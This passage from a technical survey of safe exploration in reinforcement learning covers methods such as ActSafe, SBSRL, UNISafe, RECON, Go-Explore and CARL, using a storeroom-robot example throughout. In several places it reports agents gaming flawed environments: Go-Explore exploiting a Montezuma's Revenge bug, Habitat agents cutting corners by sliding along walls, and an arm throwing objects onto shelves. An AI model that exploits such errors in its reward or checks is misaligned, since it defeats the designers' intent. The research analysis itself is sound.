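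Other methods make similar concessions. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, train a robot to check in imagination whether its next few steps are safe. The robot must first take 30,000 random steps in its environment. The network that predicts danger then trains on a mix of safe and unsafe states, and the robot has to visit enough unsafe ones to provide half the mix.

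As and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with practice in a different environment. The agent explored one simulation for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the strength of its motor or the damping of the floor. After the change, the agent sometimes exceeded the budget if it lacked the penalty for disagreement and ActSafe's method of enforcing the budget. It adapted more safely with both, though the penalty sometimes reduced its reward. Both environments were simulations, so the test only imitates a move to the real world.

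The constraint unexpectedly sped up exploration in a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards. ActSafe learned enough in a million steps of exploration to solve the task, but OPAX needed 1.25 million because it spent part of its time exploring states outside the safety limits, which ActSafe ignored. Safety limits can therefore speed up exploration when the useful states lie inside them.

### Thirty possible worlds

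The hardest calculation in ActSafe is finding the worst cost over infinitely many plausible models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a finite test. Its agent, SBSRL, draws M random models at the start and may use a policy only if the policy's predicted cost is within the budget under every one of them. As data arrives, the agent adjusts any model that falls outside the error bars.

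The method works if at least one of the random models is close to the truth. Let ζ be the largest error that counts as close, and k the number of quantities that describe the state. The chance that at least one model is close enough is at least 1 − δ if

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−k(½B² + φ)))

Here B limits how far the true dynamics depart from the designer's initial model, and φ is larger when random models rarely come within ζ of a given target. The agent keeps the predicted cost slightly below the budget to allow for the remaining error of up to ζ. With B = 1, φ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 59 models for a state described by two numbers and about 9.8 million for one described by ten.

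Vignola and colleagues found that 30 models were enough in practice. Their main experiments drew random predictions separately at each step, which is faster than following one random model throughout an episode, but the proof doesn't cover this method. On the pendulum and cart-and-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the budget on both tasks.

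SBSRL also handles curiosity differently from ActSafe, which explores for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to the task. SBSRL always pursues the task reward, but each policy must pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the best policy for the task meets that minimum, the agent uses it. Once no safe policy meets it, the agent stops exploring because the remaining safe policies wouldn't teach it much. On the pendulum task, SBSRL learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes first.

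The theorem for SBSRL also shows that the safe seed limits which policies the agent can find after the first episode. The agent can reach a policy only through a continuous series of small changes, with every policy along the way safely within the budget. Suppose the robot could safely carry crates along the ledge either very slowly or with a special grip, but would drop them with any method in between. If it starts with the slow method, it may never find the special grip.

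Vignola and colleagues then tried the method on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres, and the researchers measured unsafe behaviour by the kinetic energy the car lost when it hit them. The controller ran 60 times a second and took as input 45 numbers from the last five measurements of the car. The researchers used an ensemble of neural networks because Gaussian processes become too slow with this much data. They first trained the ensemble on recordings of real drives to supply the prior knowledge the theory requires.

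Over three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used only the ensemble's average estimate had higher costs. This is better evidence than simulation that a learned model can limit harm during real practice, but the car had already learned a good deal from the recordings, and hitting a tyre rarely does permanent damage. Vignola and colleagues say their theorems don't cover the neural-network version. They also note that the method needs somebody to reset the environment between episodes, and that it constrains the expected total cost instead of ruling out harm at each step. Both limits would matter in the storeroom.

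### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A filter between the agent and its motors can also use a world model. The filter can work with any policy, including a curious one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one called UNISafe.

The method starts with a world model trained on recordings, some of which people have labelled as failures. Inside this model, a second network learns a *safety value* for each state, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means failure is already inevitable. Before each action, a filter uses the world model to predict the state that would follow. If that state's safety value is well above zero, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter replaces the action with the safest one it has learned.

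A filter like this inherits the world model's mistakes. In an example from Seo and colleagues, the training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain forbidden area. The world model predicted that if the car drove in, it would jump to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter would have let it drive on.

UNISafe therefore counts an imagined step as a failure if the model is too uncertain about it. It measures this uncertainty with an ensemble, using the same kind of information gain as MAX. Seo and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold from held-out examples, using a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. This method guarantees that few familiar steps will trigger the filter by mistake, but not that the filter will catch dangerous steps, because nobody has examples of dangers that are missing from the data.

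How well UNISafe recognises unsafe states depends heavily on the choice of threshold. In one test, the training data never showed the car entering the unsafe area. UNISafe still recognised 95% of the unsafe states, but only 43% when the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers tested several filters on the same trained policy from 1,000 random starting positions.

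| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The method in the last row uses the variance of the ensemble's average predictions, much like the reward in Plan2Explore. It prevented slightly more failures but interrupted the robot so often that the robot ran out of time in 28% of attempts.

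Seo and colleagues also used UNISafe on a real robot arm that played Jenga, a game of removing blocks from a tower without toppling it. They trained it on 720 recordings, including 90 failures. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, it fell less often with UNISafe than with a filter that ignored uncertainty. Seo and colleagues state that the filter doesn't formally guarantee zero failures, and that a model can be wrong even about situations that resemble its training data.

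UNISafe would tend to block the pushes that Plan2Explore values most, because those have the most uncertain results, so a curious robot would learn little from exploring. Seo and colleagues suggest using uncertainty to guide further exploration as future work. ActSafe avoids this problem because it limits predicted harm, so it can allow an uncertain plan if even the worst plausible result would do little harm.

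### Two policies, one model

Chen and colleagues separate two uses of uncertainty that other methods often combine. An agent should avoid uncertain predictions when it uses its model to choose a policy, but it should sometimes seek them out when it collects data to improve the model. Their method, RECON, trains a policy for each purpose inside one shared world model.

RECON learns to imitate an expert from recordings. A network learns to score how closely any behaviour resembles the expert's. The *main policy* gets this score minus ten times the ensemble's disagreement, so it keeps to what the model knows well. The *explorer* gets

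expert score + 10 · U · G

where U is the disagreement and G is *recoverability*, a number between 0 and 1. To calculate G, the computer takes the last state of the explorer's imagined rollout and lets the main policy continue from there for five more imagined steps. G is high if the main policy's behaviour looks like the expert's again in any of the last three. Multiplying U by G sends the explorer to places where the model is uncertain but the main policy seems able to get back on track.

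The two policies take turns within every episode. Chen and colleagues divide an episode of 500 steps into 15 parts and let the explorer control ten steps in a row at a random point in each. The explorer therefore acts for 150 steps and the main policy for the other 350. All 500 steps help train the shared model. After training, only the main policy is used.

They tested RECON on eight simulated tasks, with three training runs each. The closest comparison is CMIL, an earlier method with the same main policy but no explorer. Both took the same number of steps in the environment. The table shows results for six tasks, in points for the first two and success rates for the rest. In the delayed tests, the robot's actions took effect one or two steps late.

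| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed | RECON, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper standing | 906 | 909 | 409 | 596 |
| Walker running | 421 | 594 | 133 | 185 |
| Point maze | 41% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Closing a tap | 30% | 70% | 5% | 85% |
| Pressing a handle | 75% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hammering | 0% | 2.5% | 8% | 26% |

RECON helped most where small mistakes could take the robot off the expert's path. In the point maze, CMIL's policy often drifted into a wall at a bend and had little data on how to recover. RECON's explorer spent more of its time near the expert's path.

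To test how much recoverability matters, Chen and colleagues removed G and halved the weight on disagreement to keep the comparison fair. The agent did about as well early in training but worse later, especially on the walker and the maze. Random exploration also did worse, as did a version that scored only whether the explorer's last state looked like the expert's, without imagining how the main policy would continue.

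They also checked G against what happened in the maze. The main policy usually did return to the expert's path from states with high predicted recoverability, and predictions improved when the computer imagined more steps. But disagreement was a weaker guide to the model's errors further from the expert's path, where some of the most useful exploration happens.

Chen and colleagues designed RECON to improve imitation and did not measure harm. They use "recoverable" to mean that the robot can resume expert-like behaviour, even if it has broken something. A robot that pushes a crate over the ledge and then goes back to carrying crates skilfully might score well, particularly if the broken crate is out of view.

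The world model also calculates G, so the check on the way back is only as reliable as the model. Suppose the storeroom robot considers three pushes.

| Push | Disagreement U | Imagined recoverability G | Bonus, 10 · U · G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the far corner | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Over the ledge, if the model predicts the loss | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Over the ledge, if the model wrongly predicts that the crate stops at the edge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

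If the model accurately predicts what a fall does, the bonus almost disappears and the robot has little reason to push the crate over. If it doesn't, pushing the crate over looks as attractive as pushing it into the corner. The return policy in *Leave no Trace* learned from real attempts to get back. RECON's explorer can also learn from a real fall, because the result is added to the model's training data, but by then the crate has broken.

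## How do saved simulator states make exploration free of consequences?

RECON has to predict whether the robot could recover from a push, but a simulator can save its state before the push and reload it afterwards.

### Fixed rules and exact copies

Suppose engineers build a simulated storeroom for the robot and program in gravity, friction and how hard a crate must land to break. The first simulated crate to go over the ledge falls to the concrete, even if no crate in the robot's data has ever fallen. Unlike an imagined rollout, the simulator includes what the engineers know about falling objects.

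*RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators* (Vandergrift, Elelimy and White, 2026) defines a simulator as software in which interactions are free of consequences, because it records what happens without physically enacting it. This lets experimenters do three things they can't do in the real world: run many copies at once, reset a copy to any state they choose, and try the same action repeatedly from the same state to see how the outcomes vary. For example, they could place a crate five centimetres from a ledge, push it a hundred times from exactly there, and count how often it falls. In a real storeroom, even a harmless push moves the crate, so the next push starts from somewhere else.

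A simulator's complete state isn't always available to restore. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (2025) deals with simulators that have hidden states. Anyone who wants to return such a simulator to an earlier situation may have only a record of observations and have to guess the rest. If the guess has passed tests only on observations, the next observation will be right, but later ones may not be. For example, a robot's camera can't show whether a closed crate holds bulbs or books. If the simulator restores the crate with the wrong contents, the next image may look right, but the crate may behave wrongly when it tips over. This problem doesn't arise when experimenters save the simulator's whole memory, as they can with Atari games.

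### Two ways to lose a discovery

Saved states also help with a problem unrelated to safety. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Go-Explore* that curious agents explore badly for two main reasons, which they call detachment and derailment.

*Detachment* means losing track of a promising place. For example, an agent might start every episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting curiosity reward, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. By then, its neural network has probably forgotten the route to where it stopped in the west. The route no longer earns curiosity reward either, because the agent has already seen it. Nothing leads the agent back, so half of the west maze stays unexplored.

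*Derailment* means an agent fails to get back to a place it is trying to reach. Most agents discover new things by mixing random actions into their policy, and these can also throw them off a known route. Suppose a route takes 300 precise moves and any random move ruins the attempt. If 1% of the agent's moves are random, it arrives about 5% of the time (0.99^300). If 0.1% are random, it arrives 74% of the time, but it hardly explores once it gets there because only one move in a thousand is random.

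### The Go-Explore cycle

Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs built Go-Explore, which keeps an *archive* of states it has reached. Games have too many states to store, so the program groups similar ones into *cells*. In the simplest version for Atari games, it shrinks each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels, and frames that shrink to the same image belong to the same cell. In the storeroom, a cell might be defined by the positions of the robot and a crate, rounded to the nearest pace, and whether the crate is whole. The archive starts with only the initial state, and the program repeats four steps.

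1. It chooses a cell, favouring those it has seldom visited. In a later version, the weight of a cell is 1/√(n + 1), where n counts earlier visits, so a cell with no visits is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with 99.
2. It restores the saved state for that cell.
3. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions. Each has a 95% chance of repeating the one before, which keeps the character moving in one direction for a while.
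4. It adds any new cells to the archive, each with a snapshot, the full sequence of actions that led there, and the score so far. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, the new sequence and snapshot replace the old ones.

The archive prevents detachment because the program never deletes a cell just because it rarely chooses it, and it always has some chance of choosing it again. Restoring a saved state prevents derailment because the program takes no actions to get back to the cell, so it can't make a mistake on the way. Restoring also saves computing time. In the 2019 experiments, it cut simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the stored actions from the start.

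Go-Explore has no curiosity reward and, in this phase, no neural network. Its curiosity comes from how it chooses cells. It would push crates off a simulated ledge as readily as Plan2Explore would, since a broken crate makes a new cell. But snapshots with the crate intact remain in the archive, so the next round can start from one of them. If the character in an Atari game dies, the program ignores the action that ended the game and restores another cell.

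Fixed rules can still contain mistakes. Montezuma's Revenge has a little-known bug that lets a player stay in a treasure room indefinitely and keep collecting gems. Go-Explore solved the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those its highest-scoring sequence used the bug. The researchers filtered out these sequences before training a policy. Using the bug resembles model exploitation, except that the game's programmers made the error, and more data wouldn't have corrected it.

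### From a lucky sequence to a policy

At the end of this phase, the program has a list of actions for each cell, but each list works only if the game behaves exactly as before. Researchers usually add randomness when they test agents on Atari games. In the tests of Go-Explore, each game began with up to 30 idle actions, and at every step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the previous action instead of the new one. Even without the idle actions, a sequence that changes action 20 times has a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of playing out as recorded.

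Saved states can also make a lucky route look reliable. Suppose the robot can carry a crate to the door through the aisle or by a shorter route, ten paces along a slippery ledge. At each pace on the ledge, the crate falls half the time, whatever the robot does. If the robot started again after every fall, it would need about 1,024 attempts to get one crate through. If the program saves the state after every successful pace, the robot needs only about 20 single-pace tries, and drops the crate in about ten of them. The stored sequence leaves out those falls, and because it is shorter than the route through the aisle, it replaces that route in the archive. A robot that followed it in a real storeroom would lose, on average, 1,023 of every 1,024 crates.

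Restoring a saved state makes a robot's failures harmless during the search, but it also removes them from the record of how the robot succeeded, unless somebody counts them. Ecoffet and colleagues call this the busy-highway problem, after a robot that learns to run across a busy road instead of taking a bridge.

The second phase of Go-Explore, *robustification*, trains a neural network to match the recordings' scores when the game includes randomness. It uses the backward algorithm, which Tim Salimans and Richard Chen published in 2018. The computer restores the game to a point near the end of a recording and trains the network to play on from there. Once the network scores at least as well as the recording did from that point, the computer moves the starting point a little earlier, and it repeats this until the network can play from the beginning. Rewards are never far away during this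 training, so the network doesn't have to find them by exploring. It only has to match the recording's score, so it can learn safer or faster actions than the recorded ones.

This worked in only 40% of attempts when the network learned from a single recording. When the researchers gave it ten recordings from different exploration runs, all five attempts succeeded. Several recordings also help with the busy highway, because the network can learn to use the bridge if at least one recording shows that route. If every recording uses the road, training fails, but the failure happens in the simulator, where it does no harm.

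### Two games and four shelves

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues reported improved results in *First return, then explore* (*Nature*, 2021). They tested the policies with randomness on 11 Atari games that were difficult for earlier algorithms. The policies beat the average human player on all of them and the best earlier algorithm on all but one, where both reached the maximum score. At about the same time, another agent, Agent57, also beat the human scores on all the standard Atari games, but under easier test conditions.

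| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human player | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, cells from shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, cells from the character's position and similar facts | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with such facts, returning by a learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, training raised the score well above the recordings' average of 24,758 points. But in Gravitar, the trained policies averaged only 7,588 points, compared with 13,385 for the recordings.

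Each policy in the third row of the table required 30 billion frames of experience, or about 16 years of continuous play at the game's normal speed. The policy learned from ten exploration runs of 2 billion frames each, and training took another 10 billion frames.

The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It earned a reward only for putting the object on the right shelf. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, never earned this reward in a billion frames, and a version with an added curiosity reward for rarely visited cells didn't earn it in 2 billion. Every arm they analysed that was trained with the curiosity reward had touched the object with both fingers at some point. That position gave more curiosity reward than positions where the arm merely touched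 the object, but most of the arms returned to it much less often. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as a sign of derailment, because random movements kept spoiling the grip.

Go-Explore found ways to reach every shelf within 20 million frames of exploration. The researchers then trained 200 policies, and 198 of them learned to succeed more than 98.5% of the time. Training took up to 2 billion frames. At the simulated arm's rate of 12.5 actions a second, a real arm would need about 18 days without a break for the exploration alone, and five years for 2 billion frames.

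The arm could also push the object out of its reach. The researchers capped episodes at 300 steps for the two comparison algorithms to limit the training wasted on such states. Go-Explore could restore a state with the object still within reach. Some of its recordings show the arm throwing the object onto the shelf instead of setting it down. This earned the same reward, because throwing carried no penalty in the simulator. A policy that kept throwing objects could break things outside the simulator, even if the simulated physics were perfect.

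### Going back without a snapshot

An agent in a real storeroom has no saved states to restore, but it can learn to travel back to places it has visited. In a second version of Go-Explore, a neural network learns to return to any cell in the archive. It follows the stored sequence of cells that led there and gets a small reward for each one it reaches. If it gets stuck, the program makes its actions more random. If that doesn't help, the program ends the episode.

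This version scored far less than restoring did when both had cells based on the character's position, as the last two rows of the table show. The comparison isn't exact, because the learned version used 10 to 12 billion frames and was still improving when training stopped, while the restoring version used 20 to 25 billion. The learned version had to play every journey, but on the way it discovered about twice as many new cells as random exploration did after arrival. Exploring with its learned skills after arrival uncovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did.

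Learning to return also gives some protection against the busy-highway problem. The agent can't rely on one lucky crossing, because it has to cross again on every journey, in changing traffic. A program can therefore record how often each journey succeeds and avoid replacing a reliable route with a shorter, unreliable one, though the researchers didn't need to try this. But like the return policy in *Leave no Trace*, this one learns the way back from real attempts that can fail. A failed journey in a game wastes a few seconds, but an agent in the storeroom that learns the ledge route is unreliable by taking it repeatedly will lose crates.

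When Ecoffet and colleagues announced Go-Explore, some researchers objected that restoring states was cheating. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that many tasks require a policy to handle randomness only when it is deployed, so training may use any feature of the simulator. Vandergrift and colleagues largely agree, but argue that it depends on the purpose of the experiment. If the aim is to solve the simulator, restoring is legitimate, and researchers should probably do it more. In a small test on a simulated car stuck in a valley, they reset the car to random states during the first 2 million training steps. The resulting policy outperformed one trained without these resets, even after the resets stopped.

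If the simulator stands in for an agent learning in the real world, however, restoring saved states spoils the comparison. Vandergrift and colleagues also describe less obvious ways in which many published results leave out the harm done during learning. Researchers often pause training and test the current policy without its exploratory actions, so any harm from those actions isn't counted. They also try many settings and discard the failed runs, although a storeroom owner would have to pay for the crates broken in every run.

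### Letting a language model choose where to resume

The first versions of Go-Explore used hand-written rules to choose cells and decide which states were new. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model for these decisions, GPT-4 in most of the tests. The model picks the most promising state from a list of saved ones, and the simulator restores it, as before. The model then chooses each action and judges whether each new state is interesting enough to save.

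The researchers tested this on arithmetic puzzles, a grid world called BabyAI in which the agent follows written instructions, and text adventures in which it explores rooms. They also replaced the model's decisions, one at a time, with simple rules.

| Success rate | Arithmetic puzzle | BabyAI | Cooking adventure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model makes all three choices | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
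| Saves every new state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from choosing actions sensibly, which a model trained on huge amounts of text can do before it has explored anything. The original Go-Explore was at a disadvantage because it had only 250 steps per BabyAI task, compared with millions or billions in its own experiments. Every method in the table restores saved states, so the table doesn't measure how much restoring adds. A better indication is the comparison with ReAct, which uses a language model to reason and act but has no archive. With the same number of steps, ReAct's success rate was 36 percentage points lower in the cooking adventure. In another adventure, only the method with saved states found a coin that required a long search. Each of these results is based on 25 tasks.

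Other recent methods vary the same cycle. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes GLoW, which lets a language model explore several times from one saved state and revise its notes after each attempt. The model can compare different actions from identical circumstances, which is hard to do without saved states. *Adventurer* (2025) combines saved states with a curiosity reward. It stores the most novel states from the last round of training and starts new episodes from them. If the environment can't be reset to them, episodes begin at the usual starting point.

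*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how much restoring can help in principle when an agent may return to any state it has already seen but can't jump to one it hasn't. Earlier proofs of a benefit covered various kinds of linear approximation, and the paper examines whether the benefit extends to more general kinds, such as neural networks.

A language model that only writes text can be restored to an earlier state without a special simulator. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) explains that the state is just the prompt and the text written so far, so feeding that text back into the model restores it exactly. If the model can also run commands, the state includes the computer it runs them on, and the text alone doesn't restore everything.

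## What goes wrong when behaviour found in a simulator meets the real world?

Go-Explore's simulated arm sometimes threw its object onto the shelf because the simulator did not penalise throwing. An engineer can anticipate that problem and add a penalty. Other failures come from small errors in the simulator, such as a floor with slightly too much grip, which people may not notice until a real crate falls.

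### Where simulators are wrong

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish two gaps. The reality gap is their name for the sim-to-real gap. The *performance gap* belongs to a particular policy:

performance gap = |value in simulation − value in reality|

A simulator can differ greatly from the real world (a large reality gap) and still produce policies that perform almost as well there as in simulation (a small performance gap). For example, if a simulator is wrong about how dropped crates break, the error won't affect a policy that never drops one.

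Contact is especially hard to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction changes with speed, so a crate may stick, slip and stick again during one push. To save computing time, simulators usually reduce contact to a few points or springs, so a grip that holds in the simulator may slip in reality. Real motors also lose force as the battery runs down, which simulators rarely model, and commands take time to reach them. If a command to stop arrives a tenth of a second late, a robot moving at one metre per second goes ten centimetres too far.

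Simulated people are usually simple figures that follow preset paths, so a policy can come to rely on a worker always stepping aside. Real parts also wear out and heat up. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots that handle objects, engineers can often correct errors in a simulated robot's shape, joint limits and calibration by measuring carefully. Delays, loose gears, friction and contact are harder to correct. The simulated movements may look right but be physically inconsistent with the real robot's.

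### How training finds the errors

If the robot shoves a crate towards the ledge and lets go at one metre per second, the crate slides v²/(2μg) metres, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between crate and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.5 in the simulator, the crate slides 10 cm. If μ is really 0.3, it slides 17 cm. The simulator is therefore wrong about whether the crate goes over the ledge only when the robot lets go between 10 and 17 cm from it.

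A robot that let go at random points within two metres of the danger point would do so in that band about 3% of the time. But a robot that earns more reward for working faster will learn to let go as late as the simulator allows, just over 10 cm from that point, and will then drop nearly every real crate. Training has turned a rare error into a routine one, much as it does when an agent exploits errors in a learned world model.

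Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, studied agents that had to find their way to a given point in a room, using a simulator called Habitat. When a simulated agent hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, whereas a real robot would stop. Agents trained on large amounts of simulated experience learned to use the sliding to cut corners, and some of their paths were shorter than the shortest possible route around the obstacles.

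Researchers made a 3D scan of a laboratory room and tested nine navigation models both in the scanned copy and on a small wheeled robot in the room itself. They then calculated how well the simulated scores predicted the real ones.

| | Simulator as used in a 2019 competition | After changes to its settings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for reaching the goal | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for reaching it efficiently | 0.603 | 0.875 |
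| Pairs of models in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

With the original settings, a model's success rate in the simulator barely predicted its success rate in the room. The researchers chose the new settings to maximise the correlation, so the improved figures may be somewhat optimistic for other models and rooms. The simulated agents always knew exactly where they were, but the real robot's wheel and motion sensors were wrong by about 40 cm on average. To make the comparison, the researchers had to add a laser scanner, which reduced the error to about 7 cm.

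Each pair of policies that a simulator ranks in the wrong order makes it exploitable in the sense of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, but some reversals matter more than others. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure that weights each reversal by how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is in reality. It also notes that the correlation between simulated and real results can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates.

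### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers often don't know the exact friction of the real floor. With *domain randomisation*, they give the simulator a new random friction for each episode, perhaps with a new crate weight and motor strength, and train one policy on all of them. If the policy copes with the whole range, the real storeroom should look to it like one more variation.

Suppose the simulator varies the friction between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.2 the crate slides 25 cm, so a policy that is safe across the whole range must let go at least 25 cm early. That policy is also safe on the real floor, where the crate slides 17 cm, but the robot works more slowly than one that knew the real friction.

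The policy may not be safe everywhere, though, because ordinary training maximises the average reward. If letting go at 23 cm saves enough time, training may favour doing so, even though crates break in the 5% of simulated rooms where the friction is below 0.22. If the friction in the one real storeroom is 0.21, the crate falls every time.

Domain randomisation also covers only what engineers vary, over the ranges they choose. If someone polishes the real floor and the friction falls to 0.15, the crate slides 34 cm and goes over the ledge. Engineers also can't randomise the battery if the simulator doesn't model one.

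Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, compared domain randomisation with more realistic simulation. They used a simple set of equations for a racing car and a detailed racing simulator, Assetto Corsa, which stood in for reality. The car first trained on earlier data and then learned to drive a new track in the detailed simulator, while the researchers measured how far it drove per failure.

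| Data used before the new track | Miles per failure |
|---|---|
| Simple equations, randomised | 3.4 |
| Detailed simulator, another track | 5.2 |
| Both, without randomisation | 11.3 |
| Both, with randomisation | 13.3 |

Randomising the car's grip, mass, engine force and turning inertia helped a little when the detailed data was also used, but it didn't change the best lap time. Adding the detailed data helped much more.

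### Crashing for free, then carefully

An agent could also use its varied practice to learn how unsure it should be in a new place. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, compare this to driving a rental car slowly and with wide turns until it becomes familiar. Their method, CARL, has two phases.

During *pretraining*, the agent practises in many sandboxes, each with different physics. A catastrophe usually does not end the episode, so the agent can keep collecting data after a crash. It trains an ensemble of models to predict what happens next and, if someone has labelled the dangerous states, whether a catastrophe will occur. The agent isn't told which physics it is in, so its predictions have to allow for the different possibilities.

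In the *adaptation* phase, the agent enters a new environment where a catastrophe ends the episode. Before each step, it imagines many sequences of actions. For each sequence A, its models generate N possible futures with total rewards r₁ to r_N. An ordinary planner picks the sequence with the highest average:

R(A) = (1/N) · Σᵢ rᵢ

CARL replaces this with one of two cautious scores. The version called CARL (Reward) averages only the worst outcomes:

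R_κ(A) = (1/N) · Σ rᵢ, counting only futures in the worst (100 − κ)%

The researchers set the caution κ to 50, so the planner counts only the worse half of the futures. The formula divides by N instead of by the number of futures counted, which halves every score but doesn't change the order of the scores.

CARL (State) keeps the ordinary average and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophe:

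R_λ(A) = R(A) − λ · g(A)

The agent calculates g by finding, for each step of the plan, the share of its models that predict a chance of catastrophe above a threshold β, then adding up the shares. In this example, the storeroom robot compares three ways of delivering a crate, using five models, four imagined futures and a penalty weight λ of 100.

| Plan | Rewards in four futures | Average | Average of worst two | Models that predict a broken crate | Average minus penalty |
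|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it through the aisle | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 |
| Carry it along the ledge | 10, 10, 10, −6 | 6 | 2 | 1 of 5 | −14 |
| Throw it | 12, 12, 11, 11 | 11.5 | 11 | 5 of 5 | −88.5 |

Ranking the options by average reward puts the ledge above the aisle. Averaging only the worst outcomes puts the aisle above the ledge, because one future on the ledge is bad. Throwing the crate still ranks first, though, since a broken crate doesn't lower the reward in this example. Only the penalty rules out throwing, and it works only if someone labelled broken crates as catastrophes during pretraining.

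In the experiments, λ was 10,000 times the number of models, enough for a single model's warning to outweigh any ordinary reward. But the threshold β was 0.5, so there would be no penalty even if all five models estimated a 40% chance of a broken crate. Lowering β to 0.25 would penalise this case, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it, a simulated car often failed to turn a corner and sometimes hit a different edge of the road instead.

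### Longer poles and wider cars

Zhang and colleagues tested CARL in four simulated settings, mostly on versions that differed from anything in pretraining.

| Setting | Pretraining | Test | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole lengths 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | Pole drops below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Running on two legs ("half-cheetah") | A random joint disabled | Front foot disabled, which never happened in pretraining | Head touches the floor |
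| Turning a corner in a car | Car widths 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075 to 0.2 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball sizes 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255 to 0.029 | A ball drops |

The maximum possible number of catastrophes was 30 for the pole and the car, and 450 for the balls. The most useful comparison is with an agent that had the same pretrained models and kept updating them, but planned using the ordinary average.

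With poles of length 1.5 or more, nearly all the methods failed in every round of adaptation. At 2.5, about three times the longest pole in pretraining, all of them, including CARL, failed nearly every time. CARL still earned more reward than the others because it failed later in each episode. In the storeroom, that would mean a few more deliveries before the crate broke.

In the driving task, with a car width of 0.2, twice the widest in pretraining, CARL (State) hit the edge of the road much less often than the other methods, which hit it in nearly every round. It also improved with practice and was the only method to complete the turn. In the running task, it had the fewest catastrophes and scored about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the uncautious agent. In the ball task, it dropped fewer balls than the uncautious agent at every size.

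CARL (Reward) was less reliable. It scored only 750 in the running task and dropped more balls than the uncautious agent at every size, so judging plans by their worst rewards did not work as well as knowing which states were catastrophic. CARL (State) also did slightly worse than the uncautious agent when the pole or car was within the pretraining range, where caution was less necessary.

Each pretraining episode with the balls ended when one dropped, because putting the balls back in the hand would have caused a sudden jump in the data. CARL (State) still helped there, so its benefit doesn't depend entirely on catastrophes having no consequences during pretraining. All of these tests were simulated, including the "real" environments that the agent had to adapt to.

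### A cautious policy to fall back on

CARL can plan only from what its models predict, and it has to pick a plan even when every one looks dangerous. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. This policy, called the *prior*, is trained in a simulator or on old recordings. The agent explores the real system with a second policy and switches to the prior when exploring becomes too risky.

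Like ActSafe, SOOPER works within a budget d for the expected total cost of an episode. Before each step t, it adds up two things: the discounted cost so far, c, and a cautious estimate Q of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the prior from then on. It explores only if

c + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d

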